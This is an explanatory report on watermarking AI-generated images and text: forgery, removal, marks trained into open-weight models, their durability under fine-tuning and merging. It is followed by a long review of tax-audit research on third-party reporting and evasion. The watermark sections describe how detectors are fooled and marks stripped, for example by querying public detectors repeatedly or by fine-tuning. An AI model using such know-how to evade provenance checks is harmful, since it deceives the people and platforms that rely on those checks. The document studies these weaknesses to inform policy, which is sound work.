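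Forgery is a more serious problem, since it lets someone plant evidence. A forger could make a real photograph look AI-generated or blame a company's model for a picture it never made. According to Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Reject and Report*, a forger can fake some kinds of image watermark using a single marked picture. They propose tying the watermark to what the picture shows, so that a detector can report a mismatch as a forgery. In their main tests, the detector accepted at most 1.8 per cent of forgeries and at least 99 per cent of genuine marked images.

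Public detectors make forgery easier, because a forger can keep adjusting a picture until the detector accepts it. Private detectors avoid this, but outsiders have to trust the company's verdict. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) proposes attaching a cryptographic proof that the generator embedded the mark, which anyone could check without learning the secret key. But the full proof applies only to the exact pixels, so it would fail once a platform compressed the picture. The watermark itself could survive compression, but with a weaker guarantee.

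Researchers have also proved that no watermark that preserves quality can withstand every attacker who can judge the quality of an answer and produce good variations of it. A prompt usually has many equally good answers, and only some of them can carry the mark, or the detector would flag everything. By varying the answer and checking its quality, such an attacker can eventually reach one without the mark.

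Delbianco and colleagues stress that the proof doesn't make deployed watermarks useless. It reveals little about how difficult or expensive removal is in practice, and most users never try. Gowal and colleagues, who built Google's image watermark, accept that perfect security is impossible and say they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Some companies haven't managed that. In August 2026 Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

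### What share of AI content ends up with a usable mark

The earlier formula for the marking rate multiplied the share of items that start with a mark (adoption) by the share of those marks that survive. The example below also includes detection, because a watermark in text can be intact but too faint to find. It covers only hosted generators. The adoption rate comes from the 15 of 17 files that were marked, and the example assumes the same rate for text. The detection rates for text come from Nemecek and colleagues' test, but the survival rate and the detection rate for images are invented.

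| Item | Adoption | Survival | Detection | Marking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 88% | 80% | 95% | 67% |
| Text of 400 tokens | 88% | 80% | 57% | 40% |
| Text of 200 tokens | 88% | 80% | 39% | 27% |

Now suppose that one item in ten comes from generators that do not mark their output. The overall rates fall to 60, 36 and 25 per cent. In this example, lost or undetected marks on content from hosted generators lower the rates far more than the unmarked generators do. For everyday content, a regulator might therefore gain more from better detectors and from platforms that stop stripping marks than from pursuing open-weight models.

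That conclusion doesn't apply to people who set out to deceive, since they can deliberately avoid marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues come closest to measuring this group. They searched the four platforms for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand, and identified 43 as deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33 per cent) carried a platform's AI label, counting labels the creators added themselves.

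With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. Many of the posts also predate the EU's rules, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Still, 33 per cent is well below the 61 per cent that the same platforms achieved with files taken straight from well-known generators. The difference could come from unmarked generators, lost or deliberately removed marks, or platforms failing to read existing marks, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the posts.

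## Can a mark be built into a model that anyone can download?

The marks described so far are added by code outside the model, and people who run the model on their own computers can leave that code out. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted that removing Stable Diffusion's watermark takes one line of code, and used this to argue for building the mark into the model. They changed the model's weights so that the ordinary code produces a marked picture without any extra step.

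If a mark can be built into a model's weights, a developer that only publishes the weights could still mark what other people generate with them. The EU's Code encourages this but doesn't require it.

### Training an image generator to mark its pictures

Stable Diffusion and many later generators make a picture in two stages. A diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that represents the picture. A decoder then turns the latent into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues put their mark in the decoder:

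1. They trained two small networks together, one to hide a 48-bit message in a picture and one to read it back. The training included crops and compression, so that the reader would cope with them. They then discarded the first network and kept the reader, called the extractor.
2. They chose one fixed message and adjusted the decoder's weights to minimise

loss = message loss + *λ* × image loss

The message loss is low when the extractor reads the chosen bits from the decoder's pictures. The image loss is low when those pictures look like those from the original decoder. *λ* sets the balance between the two losses. The adjustment used fewer than 500 images and took a minute on one graphics processor.

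To check a picture, the developer runs the extractor and counts how many of the 48 bits match. Each bit should match half the time in an unmarked picture, so the developer can calculate the false alarm rate in advance. A detector that requires 41 matches would wrongly flag about three unmarked pictures in ten million. Fernandez and colleagues set a stricter threshold of one false alarm in a billion and still detected 99 per cent of unedited pictures. They detected 84 per cent after cropping each picture to a tenth of its size, and 65 per cent after a milder crop combined with a colour change and JPEG compression.

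DISTSEAL, a method from Meta published in January 2026, can put the mark in either stage. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, first trained a network *W* that marks the latent *z* before the decoder sees it:

marked latent = *z* + *ε* × *W*(*z*, *m*)

Here *m* is a 64-bit message and *ε* sets the strength of the mark. The training aimed to let an extractor recover the message after typical edits and to make the marked pictures hard for another network to tell from real ones.

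The researchers then trained the generator to produce the mark without *W*. For the diffusion model, they continued its normal training with marked latents as the targets, all carrying the same message. They trained the decoder to turn an unmarked latent into the picture that the original decoder would have made from the marked one, with an extra reward for a readable message. Stable Signature's training has no marked picture for the decoder to copy, and including one seems to help. When the researchers trained the same decoder both ways and then cropped, compressed and darkened the pictures, the extractor read 91 per cent of the bits correctly with DISTSEAL and at most 78 per cent with Stable Signature's objective.

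| Where the mark is | Bits correct, unedited pictures | Bits correct, average over edits | Quality score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | n/a | n/a | 10.66 |
| Diffusion model | 99.5% | 94.8% | 10.90 |
| Decoder | 99.99% | 96.8% | 11.48 |

The mark barely changed FID, a quality score that measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs. Results were somewhat worse for a second kind of generator, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens as a language model builds a sentence. When the mark was in the part that generates the tokens, 89 per cent of bits were correct on average.

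These test models generate images from a thousand fixed categories, such as dog breeds, and don't accept free-form prompts, so the results may not carry over to a generator like FLUX. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) describes a mark for text-guided image editing in Stable Diffusion 3, which is closer to what people use. The mark changes only the values of the weights, not the model's structure, so there is no separate module that someone could find and remove. It appears as a grid-like texture that is hard to see without looking closely.

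### What fine-tuning does to an image mark

People who download an image model often fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own pictures to get a particular style or subject. Most of them have no interest in the watermark. Rebuffi and colleagues imitated such a user by fine-tuning their marked models on 50 unmarked pictures from a single category. They used LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

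After 2,500 steps of gentle training, the extractor read 82 per cent of the bits correctly from the diffusion model's pictures. With more aggressive training, the figure fell to 70 per cent. For the token-based generator, accuracy fell to 76 per cent with gentle training and 65 per cent with more aggressive training.

Those numbers look better than they are, because guessing would get 50 per cent of the bits right. With a 64-bit message, a detector must require 51 matching bits (80 per cent) to keep false alarms to about one in a million. After gentle fine-tuning, the average picture only just passes. After aggressive fine-tuning, the average falls to about 45 matching bits, and lowering the threshold to 45 would wrongly flag roughly one unmarked picture in 1,300. A platform that checked ten million real photographs a day would then flag nearly 8,000 of them by mistake.

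A mark in the decoder avoids this problem because this kind of fine-tuning changes the diffusion model but not the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the decoder when people are likely to keep modifying the generator. They recommend marking the diffusion model when an unmarked version of the decoder is already public, so the more durable option isn't always available.

### Training a language model to mark its text

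The usual way to put a text watermark into a model's weights is distillation, in which the developer runs a model with an ordinary watermark switched on and trains a copy to imitate its output. An ordinary watermark favours words according to a secret rule that looks random, which a neural network struggles to learn. In a test in *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a detector scored marked text above unmarked text 99 per cent of the time when the original watermark was running, but only 84 per cent with the copy, which had learned only part of the rule the detector was testing for.

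OpenMarkX is a platform for testing such marks, and it includes the researchers' own method, OpenMark. OpenMark adapts the marking rule to the model. A small network, called the policy, takes the previous ten words as input and gives every token in the vocabulary a score between −1 and 1. OpenMark multiplies these scores by a strength setting and adds them to the original model's logits, the raw numbers from which a model calculates its probabilities. The original model with this adjustment is the teacher, and the copy that the developer will release is the student.

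In the earlier weather sentence, "overcast" was twice as likely as "grey". If the policy scores them −0.5 and +0.5 and the strength is 1, "grey" becomes the likelier word, by about 1.4 to 1. The student learns to give the same altered probabilities directly from its weights. Its main objective is to minimise the average of

KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

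where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The policy trains on the same objective, so it moves towards preferences that the student can pick up. The easiest preference to learn is none at all, so Xue and colleagues added penalties that keep the scores away from zero and stop the policy from favouring the same words everywhere. Another term makes the student less sensitive to the changes in its weights that would do most to weaken the mark.

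The developer releases the student and keeps the policy private for detection. The detector averages the scores that the policy gives to each token in a suspicious text, without needing the prompt. Xue and colleagues set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of human-written passages would exceed it, and then detected 92 per cent of 200-token passages from Llama-3-8B.

That is far above the 39 per cent that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text at the same length, but the tests differed. Xue and colleagues had the model continue ordinary web text, which usually leaves plenty of choice between words. OpenMark also distorts the model's probabilities, while SynthID-Text leaves them unchanged on average. This distortion raised perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict, from 3.6 to 4.2. The marked model's scores on four standard reasoning tests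 fell by at most 0.43 percentage points, but the accuracy of an agent built on a similar model fell by 8.4 per cent relative to the unmarked version.

### What later changes do to a text mark

A mark that only survives in untouched weights would miss a good deal of open-weight use. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, introduced the term durability for a mark's ability to survive the ordinary things people do to a model after downloading it. They listed four:

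- quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory
- pruning, which sets some weights to zero
- fine-tuning
- merging, which combines the weights of two or more models

None of the methods they tested in early 2025 survived all four. OpenMark does better than its predecessors in most cases, but it has the same weak points. The table gives detection rates for Llama-3-8B, again at a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

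| Change to the released model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 79–91% | 81–83% |
| Half the weights pruned | 84–89% | 78–80% |
| Merging in equal parts with an unmarked model | 28% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |

Two other teams found the same general pattern. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, fine-tuned a marked model on subjects such as German and maths. Detection fell from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent on the fine-tuned subject, and to between 28 and 40 per cent on other subjects. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, placed their mark in the model's last layer and then trained the model to follow instructions. They could still detect every passage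 of news-like text, but only 70 per cent of the model's answers to instructions. This is probably because ordinary training text is unmarked, so a model trained on it learns unmarked word choices, especially for the kind of writing that text contains.

Developers can make a mark more durable. When Xue and colleagues increased the text used for the initial marking from 64 million to 160 million tokens, detection after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning rose from 37 to 72 per cent, at a looser threshold with 5 per cent false alarms. But perplexity, for which lower is better, rose from 4.2 to 5.3. Scharff and colleagues simulated merging during training, which raised detection for one common merging method by 25 percentage points on average without making the unmerged model noticeably worse. A developer competing on quality will probably accept simulated merging more readily than marking with more text.

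Even a weak mark can be useful when a platform checks many passages from the same account. Suppose it checks 20 passages of 200 tokens each, at the 17 per cent detection rate in the last row of the table. If each result is independent, 88 per cent of accounts that post the fine-tuned model's output would have at least two passages flagged, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of accounts that post unmarked text. That could help an investigator trace a network of automated accounts, but it wouldn't justify labelling any single post.

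### Who would still produce marked output?

There is good evidence that built-in marks work for people who keep the defaults, meaning those who download the weights, run the sample script and never think about watermarks. The image and text marks both work with ordinary code, and the text marks mostly survive the quantization that lets a large model fit on a home PC. For these users, *r* in the marking-rate formula (the share of items generated with marking left on) would be close to 100 per cent. Someone who fakes a receipt on a whim probably keeps the defaults, so some casual fakes would carry a mark.

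But a built-in mark depends on the developer adding it before release. In 2025 Rijsbosch and colleagues found adequate watermarking in only 38 per cent of the image generators they studied.

The evidence is mixed on whether a mark survives fine-tuning done for unrelated reasons, such as when a shop trains a chatbot on its product manuals. An image mark in the decoder should survive, but one in the diffusion model fades, and a text mark can become too weak to find in a single passage. Many of these users also share their modified models. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face alone. Even someone who downloads one of these and changes no settings gets a weakened mark, or none.

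A determined user who has the weights can weaken or avoid any of these marks, as their designers acknowledge. Xue and colleagues accept that no mark in the weights can survive unlimited modification, and Rebuffi and colleagues accept that removal remains possible. Still, a built-in mark can be harder to remove than a line of code. In 2023 tests by Fernandez and colleagues, attempts to train the mark out of the decoder tended to damage the pictures before the mark was gone. That extra effort matters only if the user has no easier option, and for now users can pick a model that never had a mark.

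### The models already released

No rule can recall the unmarked models that people have already downloaded. Gloaguen and colleagues put the number of language models on Hugging Face at almost 200,000 in early 2025, with more than 200 million downloads. Even if the site deleted every model, the copies on private disks would remain. A developer can publish a marked version of an old model, but nobody has to switch to it, and some marking methods don't work on models that are already public. Bakshi and colleagues note that they can't apply OpenStamp to a model whose original weights are public, because its detector compares how probable a text is under the marked weights and under the original ones, which the developer must keep secret.

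Older models might still matter less over time if newer ones are so much better that people stop using the old ones. How fast that happens depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January in general capability, mostly in text. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks may be the better guide because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

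For images, the best evidence comes from websites where people choose between two pictures without knowing which model made them. Each model gets a rating, and the gap between two ratings implies how often people would prefer one model to the other. In January 2026, Arena (2026) gave the top closed model 1,238 points and a downloadable model from Tencent 1,150, so voters would choose Tencent's picture about 38 per cent of the time. A later snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* put the best open-weight model 109 points behind GPT Image 2, which implies a win rate of about 35 per cent. At the end of November, the best open model in Arena's art category had 86 per cent of the leader's 1,422 points, which implies a win rate of about 24 per cent. Art is only one category, so this doesn't show that the overall gap has widened.

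None of these comparisons covers video or voice, and there is no good reason to assume the same lag for them. A lag may protect people least from voice cloning, because a phone scammer's clone only has to sound right over a poor line.

The same reasoning applies to pictures. A model that can make a convincing fake photograph of a minister taking a bribe today will still be able to make one in five years. People who make advertisements or illustrations will want the newest model and would pick up its mark when they upgrade. Deceivers can keep using an old one for as long as its output convinces anyone. But old models may become easier to detect, because classifiers work best on generators that the classifiers' developers have had time to study. Young and colleagues' accuracy estimate for Microsoft's classifiers applied only to known generators, and a fixed stock of old models would gradually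 become well known, except for the many modified versions.

For uses that need high capability, a rule on future releases could achieve more. If every open-weight model released from now on carried a durable mark, the best unmarked model would go from about four months behind the closed frontier today to about sixteen months behind in a year, going by Epoch AI's general estimate. But this requires every capable developer to take part, including the Chinese ones that haven't signed the EU's Code. A single competitive release without a mark would cut the lag back to a few months, and that model could never be recalled either.

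## What do tax audits show about income that nobody else reports?

People will be able to run unmarked models for years, so the effect of a mandate depends on whether they choose covered or uncovered tools. Tax researchers have long studied a similar choice by comparing income that third parties report with income that only the taxpayer reports. The most detailed evidence for this comparison comes from Denmark, where the tax agency audited thousands of people at random.

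### When evasion pays

The standard economic model of evasion dates from 1972, when Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the economics of crime to tax returns. A taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that the authority may find out about the rest. In the simplest version the taxpayer is risk-neutral, which means caring only about the average outcome. Let *p* be the probability of detection and *f* the penalty as a share of the evaded tax, payable on top of the tax itself. For each krone of tax evaded,

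expected gain = 1 − *p* × (1 + *f*)

Evasion therefore pays whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *f*). If *f* is 0.5, the cut-off is two-thirds. Someone who evades 1,000 kroner of tax then pays 1,500 if caught. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost is 75 kroner and the expected net gain is 925. With an 80 per cent chance, the expected cost is 1,200 kroner, so declaring everything is better. The tax rate doesn't affect the cut-off, because a higher rate raises the saving and the penalty in the same proportion.

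Real audit rates are far below two-thirds. At the time of the experiment, the Danish tax agency, SKAT, audited about 4 per cent of individual returns and rarely imposed fines. With so few audits and fines, nearly everyone should hide nearly everything, but most people don't. Fear of risk explains part of the difference, but simulations and laboratory experiments with realistic audit rates and penalties still produce much more cheating than tax authorities find in developed countries. Several economists concluded that guilt, shame or a sense of duty must be keeping people honest.

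### How a second report changes the calculation

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, offer a less flattering explanation. In their version of the model, *p* is not a fixed number. It rises as the taxpayer hides more, and the taxpayer stops hiding income at the point where

*p* × (1 + *f*) × (1 + *ε*) = 1

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the detection probability rises when hidden income rises by 1 per cent. It matters because hiding one more krone also raises the chance that the kroner the taxpayer has already hidden will be detected.

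Suppose the tax rate is 40 per cent, *f* is 0.5, and hiding 10,000 kroner carries a 10 per cent risk of detection. The taxpayer saves 4,000 kroner in tax and faces an expected bill of 600, for a net gain of 3,400. If hiding 11,000 kroner raises the risk to 16 per cent, the saving rises to 4,400 and the expected bill to 1,056, so the net gain falls to 3,344. A purely selfish taxpayer would therefore hide 10,000 kroner rather than 11,000, even though a 16 per cent risk is far below the two-thirds cut-off.

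With third-party reporting, the probability of detection is close to 1 for anyone who declares less than the total that third parties have reported, and it falls steeply once the declared amount reaches that total. A Dane might earn 300,000 kroner in wages and 20,000 from weekend repair jobs paid in cash. The employer has already reported the wages to SKAT, the tax authority, so a computer check would catch a return that showed only 290,000. A return that showed exactly 300,000 would match everything on file, and an inspector would need other evidence to find the repair income.

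A self-interested taxpayer will therefore declare all the wages and little or none of the repair income. If the Dane hides all 20,000 kroner, the evasion rate is about 6 per cent of total income but 100 per cent of self-reported income. In a country where third parties report nearly all income, the model predicts little evasion overall but a lot in self-reported income. It also predicts that tougher enforcement will visibly affect only the self-reported part.

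### What the Danish auditors found

SKAT drew a sample of 25,020 employees (a category that included pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people. In 2007 it set out to audit a randomly chosen half of them on their 2006 income. Inspectors checked every item on each return, and the work took up 21 per cent of SKAT's audit resources that year. The taxpayers did not know when they filed that they would be audited, and SKAT did not tell them afterwards that the audit was part of a study. SKAT did not audit the other half, even if a return would normally have triggered an audit.

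SKAT already held reports from employers, banks and other third parties, so the researchers could separate the income those parties had reported from the income only the taxpayer had reported. They could then compare the inspectors' corrections to each.

| Type of income | Evasion rate if a third party reported it | Evasion rate if only the taxpayer reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Total net income | 0.3% | 37% |
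| Positive items only (deductions and losses left out) | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

Third parties reported about 95 per cent of net income, so evasion was only 1.8 per cent of income overall. The remaining 5 per cent, which only taxpayers reported, accounted for 87 per cent of the evasion inspectors detected.

The 37 per cent figure that people usually quote may exaggerate evasion, as Kleven and colleagues acknowledge, because it is a share of net self-reported income. Net income is what remains after deductions and losses, which in Denmark nearly cancel the positive amounts. Someone with 50,000 kroner in fees and 40,000 in deductions has a net income of 10,000, so hiding 4,000 comes to 8 per cent of the fees but 40 per cent of the net income. The 15.8 per cent rate avoids this problem and is still about 80 times the rate for third-party reported items. Both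 rates leave out evasion that the inspectors missed, and they probably missed more of it in self-reported income, which leaves few records.

The abstract of the published version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues' *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), describes evasion as "close to zero" for third-party reported income and "substantial" for self-reported income. It gives no percentages, which makes it a safer summary.

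The self-employment row helps to rule out the explanation that the self-employed are simply less honest than employees. Some of them do contract work for firms that report the payments to SKAT, and on that income they evaded less than 1 per cent. Withholding also seems to explain little of the difference. Employers usually deduct tax from wages as well as reporting them, but where a third party reported income without withholding any tax, the evasion rate was still only 2.1 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent where it did both.

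### How people responded to audits and threats

The year after the audits, the people SKAT had audited increased their declared net income by about 2,550 kroner more than those it had not. That is 45 per cent of the amount the inspectors had added to the average return. Self-reported income made up 91 per cent of the increase, and the effect on third-party reported income was too small to distinguish from zero. Taxpayers had presumably learned that SKAT was better at finding hidden income than they had thought, but they already knew that it could see their wages.

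SKAT also sent letters to some of the employees about a month before the filing deadline of 1 May 2008. It told a randomly chosen third that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half the people in their group. The rest received no letter.

Danish taxpayers start from a return that the tax agency, SKAT, has already filled in with third-party information, so any change they make is self-reported. Among employees who received no audit letter, 13.4 per cent changed their net income. Receiving a letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all of the increase came from changes that raised the taxpayer's own bill. A letter announcing a certain audit had about twice the effect of one giving a 50 per cent chance. Some recipients complained to SKAT about being singled out. The researchers suspect that these people were honest, since someone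 evading tax would be unlikely to want attention.

These effects are modest for such drastic threats. But even a certain audit may not uncover a cash payment if the inspector has no record of it. The letters also went only to employees, who tend to have little self-reported income to correct. SKAT found it impractical to include the self-employed, who had the most income to hide.

The amount of tax people can save by hiding income seems to matter less than the risk of detection. Denmark's top income tax bracket began at 318,700 kroner, where the tax on each extra krone rose from 49 to 62 per cent. Far more self-employed people declared an income around that threshold than just above or below it. Kleven and colleagues found that this cluster shrank somewhat after inspectors corrected the returns, which implies that some people had got there by hiding income. But most of the cluster remained.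 Those people had kept their taxable income down by legal means or by earning less, or had hidden income that the inspectors missed.

### Unwilling or unable?

In their Danish study, Kleven and colleagues concluded that people pay their taxes mostly because they are unable to cheat, rather than because they are unwilling to. Danes hid very little of the income that SKAT could check but a good deal of the income it couldn't. The researchers also tried to predict which taxpayers' returns the inspectors would correct. Information on the return, mainly whether the person had self-reported income and how much, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, while sex, age, marital status, church membership and other social and economic characteristics together explained about 2 per cent.

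Still, as far as the inspectors could tell, taxpayers declared about 84 per cent of positive self-reported income, although the risk in hiding it was low. The true share is lower, because the inspectors missed some evasion. Some people may have hidden only a modest amount because hiding more would have looked suspicious. But some were probably just unwilling to cheat, and Kleven and colleagues accept that moral and cultural factors may play a part. The experiment convincingly explains why evasion is low overall in Denmark, but it doesn't show that everyone cheats when they get the chance.

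### The same pattern in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) groups income by its "visibility", meaning how much of it third parties report and whether they withhold tax. The latest figures come from its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Visibility | Main examples | Share of income misreported | Projected tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, with withholding | Wages and salaries | 1% | $9 billion |
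| Substantial reporting, no withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or no reporting | Sole proprietors, rents, farms | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership income and capital gains, which third parties report only in part, account for another $71 billion. Income with little or no reporting accounts for almost half of the $381 billion that the IRS expected to lose because individuals understated their income tax.

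The percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS says in its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) that it assumed people's behaviour had not changed since. The dollar figures for 2022 therefore reflect growth in incomes, not a new measurement of how honestly people report them. The IRS had scheduled an update for autumn 2025, but it still had no release date in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

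The Danish study counts only what inspectors found, while the IRS adds an estimate of what its examiners missed, so the figures of 55 and 37 per cent also don't show that Americans cheat more than Danes. The IRS compares the results of different examiners and scales up the total to what the best of them would have found. This adjustment raised the estimated annual loss from sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

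Of every $100 that sole proprietors should have declared, they declared $45 and left out $55. If the examiners found the same share of the missing income as of the missing tax, they found about $23 of that $55, and the rest is an estimate. Without that estimate, the misreporting rate would be about a third ($23 of the $68 declared or found) instead of 55%.

Not all misreporting is deliberate, either. In the unadjusted results of the audits that the GAO analysed, about 65 per cent of people with sole proprietor income had declared too little, by $13,500 on average, but 7.5 per cent had declared too much, presumably by mistake. The IRS lacks the data to separate fraud from honest error. Reporting by employers removes opportunities for both, so part of the difference between 1 and 55 per cent may come from fewer mistakes rather than less cheating.

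### Why employers don't help their workers cheat

All of this depends on third parties telling the truth. An employer and a worker could agree to report half the real wage and share the tax they save. Under the 1972 model, this would seem to be in their financial interest when audit rates are low and penalties are mild.

In 2009, Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez, three of the economists behind the Danish study, developed a theory of why this seldom happens in large firms. A business with many employees needs accurate records of what it pays and sells to operate, and many of those employees see the records. If the firm reports false wages, any one of them can expose the scheme by giving the true records to the tax authority, and might do so after a quarrel or a dismissal, out of conscience, or for a reward.

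The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know about the scheme. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent in a firm with five employees and above 99 per cent in a firm with 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The authority hardly needs to audit the large firm, because *p* is already far above the two-thirds cut-off.

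The theory also implies that third-party reporting should fail where collusion can survive, which Kleven and colleagues say can happen in sufficiently small firms and in firms that keep their business off the books. A family restaurant that pays two cousins in cash has few potential informants and no records for them to hand over. The Danish audits fit this, since people who worked in firms with fewer than ten employees were more likely to have misreported, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of self-reported income. That is only a correlation, and small firms differ from large ones in many other ways.

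So a third party's report is reliable when the third party keeps records that are hard to falsify and enough people could reveal the truth, not just because the law requires the report.

### What a single round of audits can't show

SKAT chose at random whom to audit and whom to threaten, but not whose income a third party would report. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people declare more when they think they are more likely to be caught. Its evidence that third-party reporting reduces evasion is weaker, because people who earn self-reported income may already differ from other taxpayers. Someone who wants to hide income has a reason to become a self-employed decorator and take payment in cash. If the law made every customer report every payment, that person might look for another way to cheat, and evasion would then fall by less than the difference between 15.8 and 0.2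 per cent.

The low evasion rate on self-employment income that third parties report reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. A consultant who invoices large companies may have a different attitude to tax from a decorator who works for households. Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such differences, though they find it implausible that these explain the whole pattern. That seems a fair judgement, given how large the gap is and how closely people's responses to audits and letters matched the model.

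A snapshot also can't show whether the evasion in self-reported income was always there or moved there. In two hypothetical countries, workers hide 60 million kroner of wages and 40 million of business income each year. Both countries pass a law that makes employers report wages, and wage evasion falls to almost nothing. Evasion of business income stays at 40 million in the first country but rises to 90 million in the second, where workers ask for part of their pay as cash fees.

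The law removed 60 per cent of evasion in the first country and only 10 per cent in the second. Yet audits after the change would find nearly all the remaining evasion in self-reported income in both countries, as they did in Denmark. To learn where the law removed more evasion, researchers have to follow the same taxpayers or businesses from before a reporting rule takes effect to afterwards.

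## When tax reporting expands, does evasion shrink or move?

Several teams of economists have followed taxpayers in this way, and their answers differ widely. When Ecuador's tax authority confronted companies with evidence of their sales, nearly all the evasion it corrected reappeared elsewhere on the tax return. When more than 100 countries began to exchange bank data, most of the money that Danes would otherwise have hidden abroad came home or became visible. One ratio makes these results easier to compare:

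displacement share = rise in uncovered evasion ÷ fall in covered evasion

In the hypothetical country where workers took part of their pay as cash fees, wage evasion fell by 60 million kroner and evasion of business income rose by 50 million, so the displacement share is 83 per cent. If the share were 100 per cent, the reporting rule would change how people cheat but raise no extra tax.

### Another line of the same tax return

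The easiest way to move evasion is to enter a false number elsewhere on the tax form. A company pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs, so if the tax authority learns its revenue, the company can still overstate its costs.

For years, Ecuador's tax authority, the SRI, collected data on companies' sales from their customers, card companies, customs and banks, but rarely used it. In 2011 and 2012 it compared this data with old tax returns. It then emailed almost 8,000 companies that had declared too little revenue for 2008, 2009 or 2010 and asked them to file corrections. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the companies' returns before and after the emails. Those business years were already over, so the companies could change only what they declared. The study had no control group, but companies that received no email almost never amended an old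 return.

Most companies ignored the request. Between 11 and 19 per cent filed an amendment, depending on the year. Some emails never arrived. The SRI could prosecute a company for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do.

The companies that did respond disclosed as little extra revenue as they could. For 2009 and 2010, the SRI had told companies its own estimate of their revenue. Those that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of those that amended their returns matched the SRI's figure exactly. For 2008, the SRI had mentioned a discrepancy without giving the amount, and companies added only 36 cents per dollar, evidently because they guessed that the SRI knew less than it did.

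The companies also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. At these average rates, a company with a discrepancy of $100,000 would report about $93,000 more revenue and $89,000 more costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $3,700. If all the added costs were false, the displacement share was 96 per cent. Companies tended to add costs that are hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

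Some of those costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a small profit looks less suspicious in a small company, so an evader has a reason to understate both revenue and costs. In the full population of companies, 26 per cent of returns showed lower costs than other parties had reported. But honest mistakes can't explain much of the pattern, since 28 per cent of the companies that the SRI contacted had originally declared no revenue. The SRI would have needed a full audit to separate real costs from invented ones, and third-party reporting is supposed to make such audits unnecessary. Evaders can also use fake receipts, a type of fraud that *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) calls a major threat to third-party reporting.

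The United States, a richer country with a stronger tax authority, had a similar experience. From 2011, card processors and services such as PayPal had to report each business's electronic takings to the IRS on a new form, the 1099-K. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017) studied the returns of all US sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. About one million of the 23 million received the form.

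Overall, the new form made little difference to the receipts that sole proprietors declared. Some proprietors already had clients who reported payments to the IRS, so the form should have affected them less than the others. Yet declared receipts grew at almost the same rate in both groups.

Slemrod and colleagues found a clear response only among businesses that declared receipts equal to or slightly above the total on the form. This group would include a hairdresser who took $40,000 by card and $20,000 in cash but declared exactly $40,000, as well as an honest online shop that accepts only cards. In 2011, businesses that matched the form exactly declared about 20 per cent more receipts than they otherwise would have, but also about 17 per cent more expenses, mostly under "Other Expenses". The researchers detected no clear effect on these businesses' net income.

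Among businesses whose returns matched the form exactly, about 30 per cent filed a business return because of it. Those returns give the IRS a record to work from, but new filers were especially likely to declare expenses exactly equal to their receipts, which left no profit to tax.

These estimates describe the businesses that reacted, because the researchers could identify them only by how they reported after the form arrived. The estimates also cover just two years, and the IRS had promised not to penalise honest mistakes on the forms in the first year. Without audit data, the researchers couldn't tell how many of the new expenses were false, or whether some businesses had steered customers towards cash.

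### Rules that made customers into witnesses

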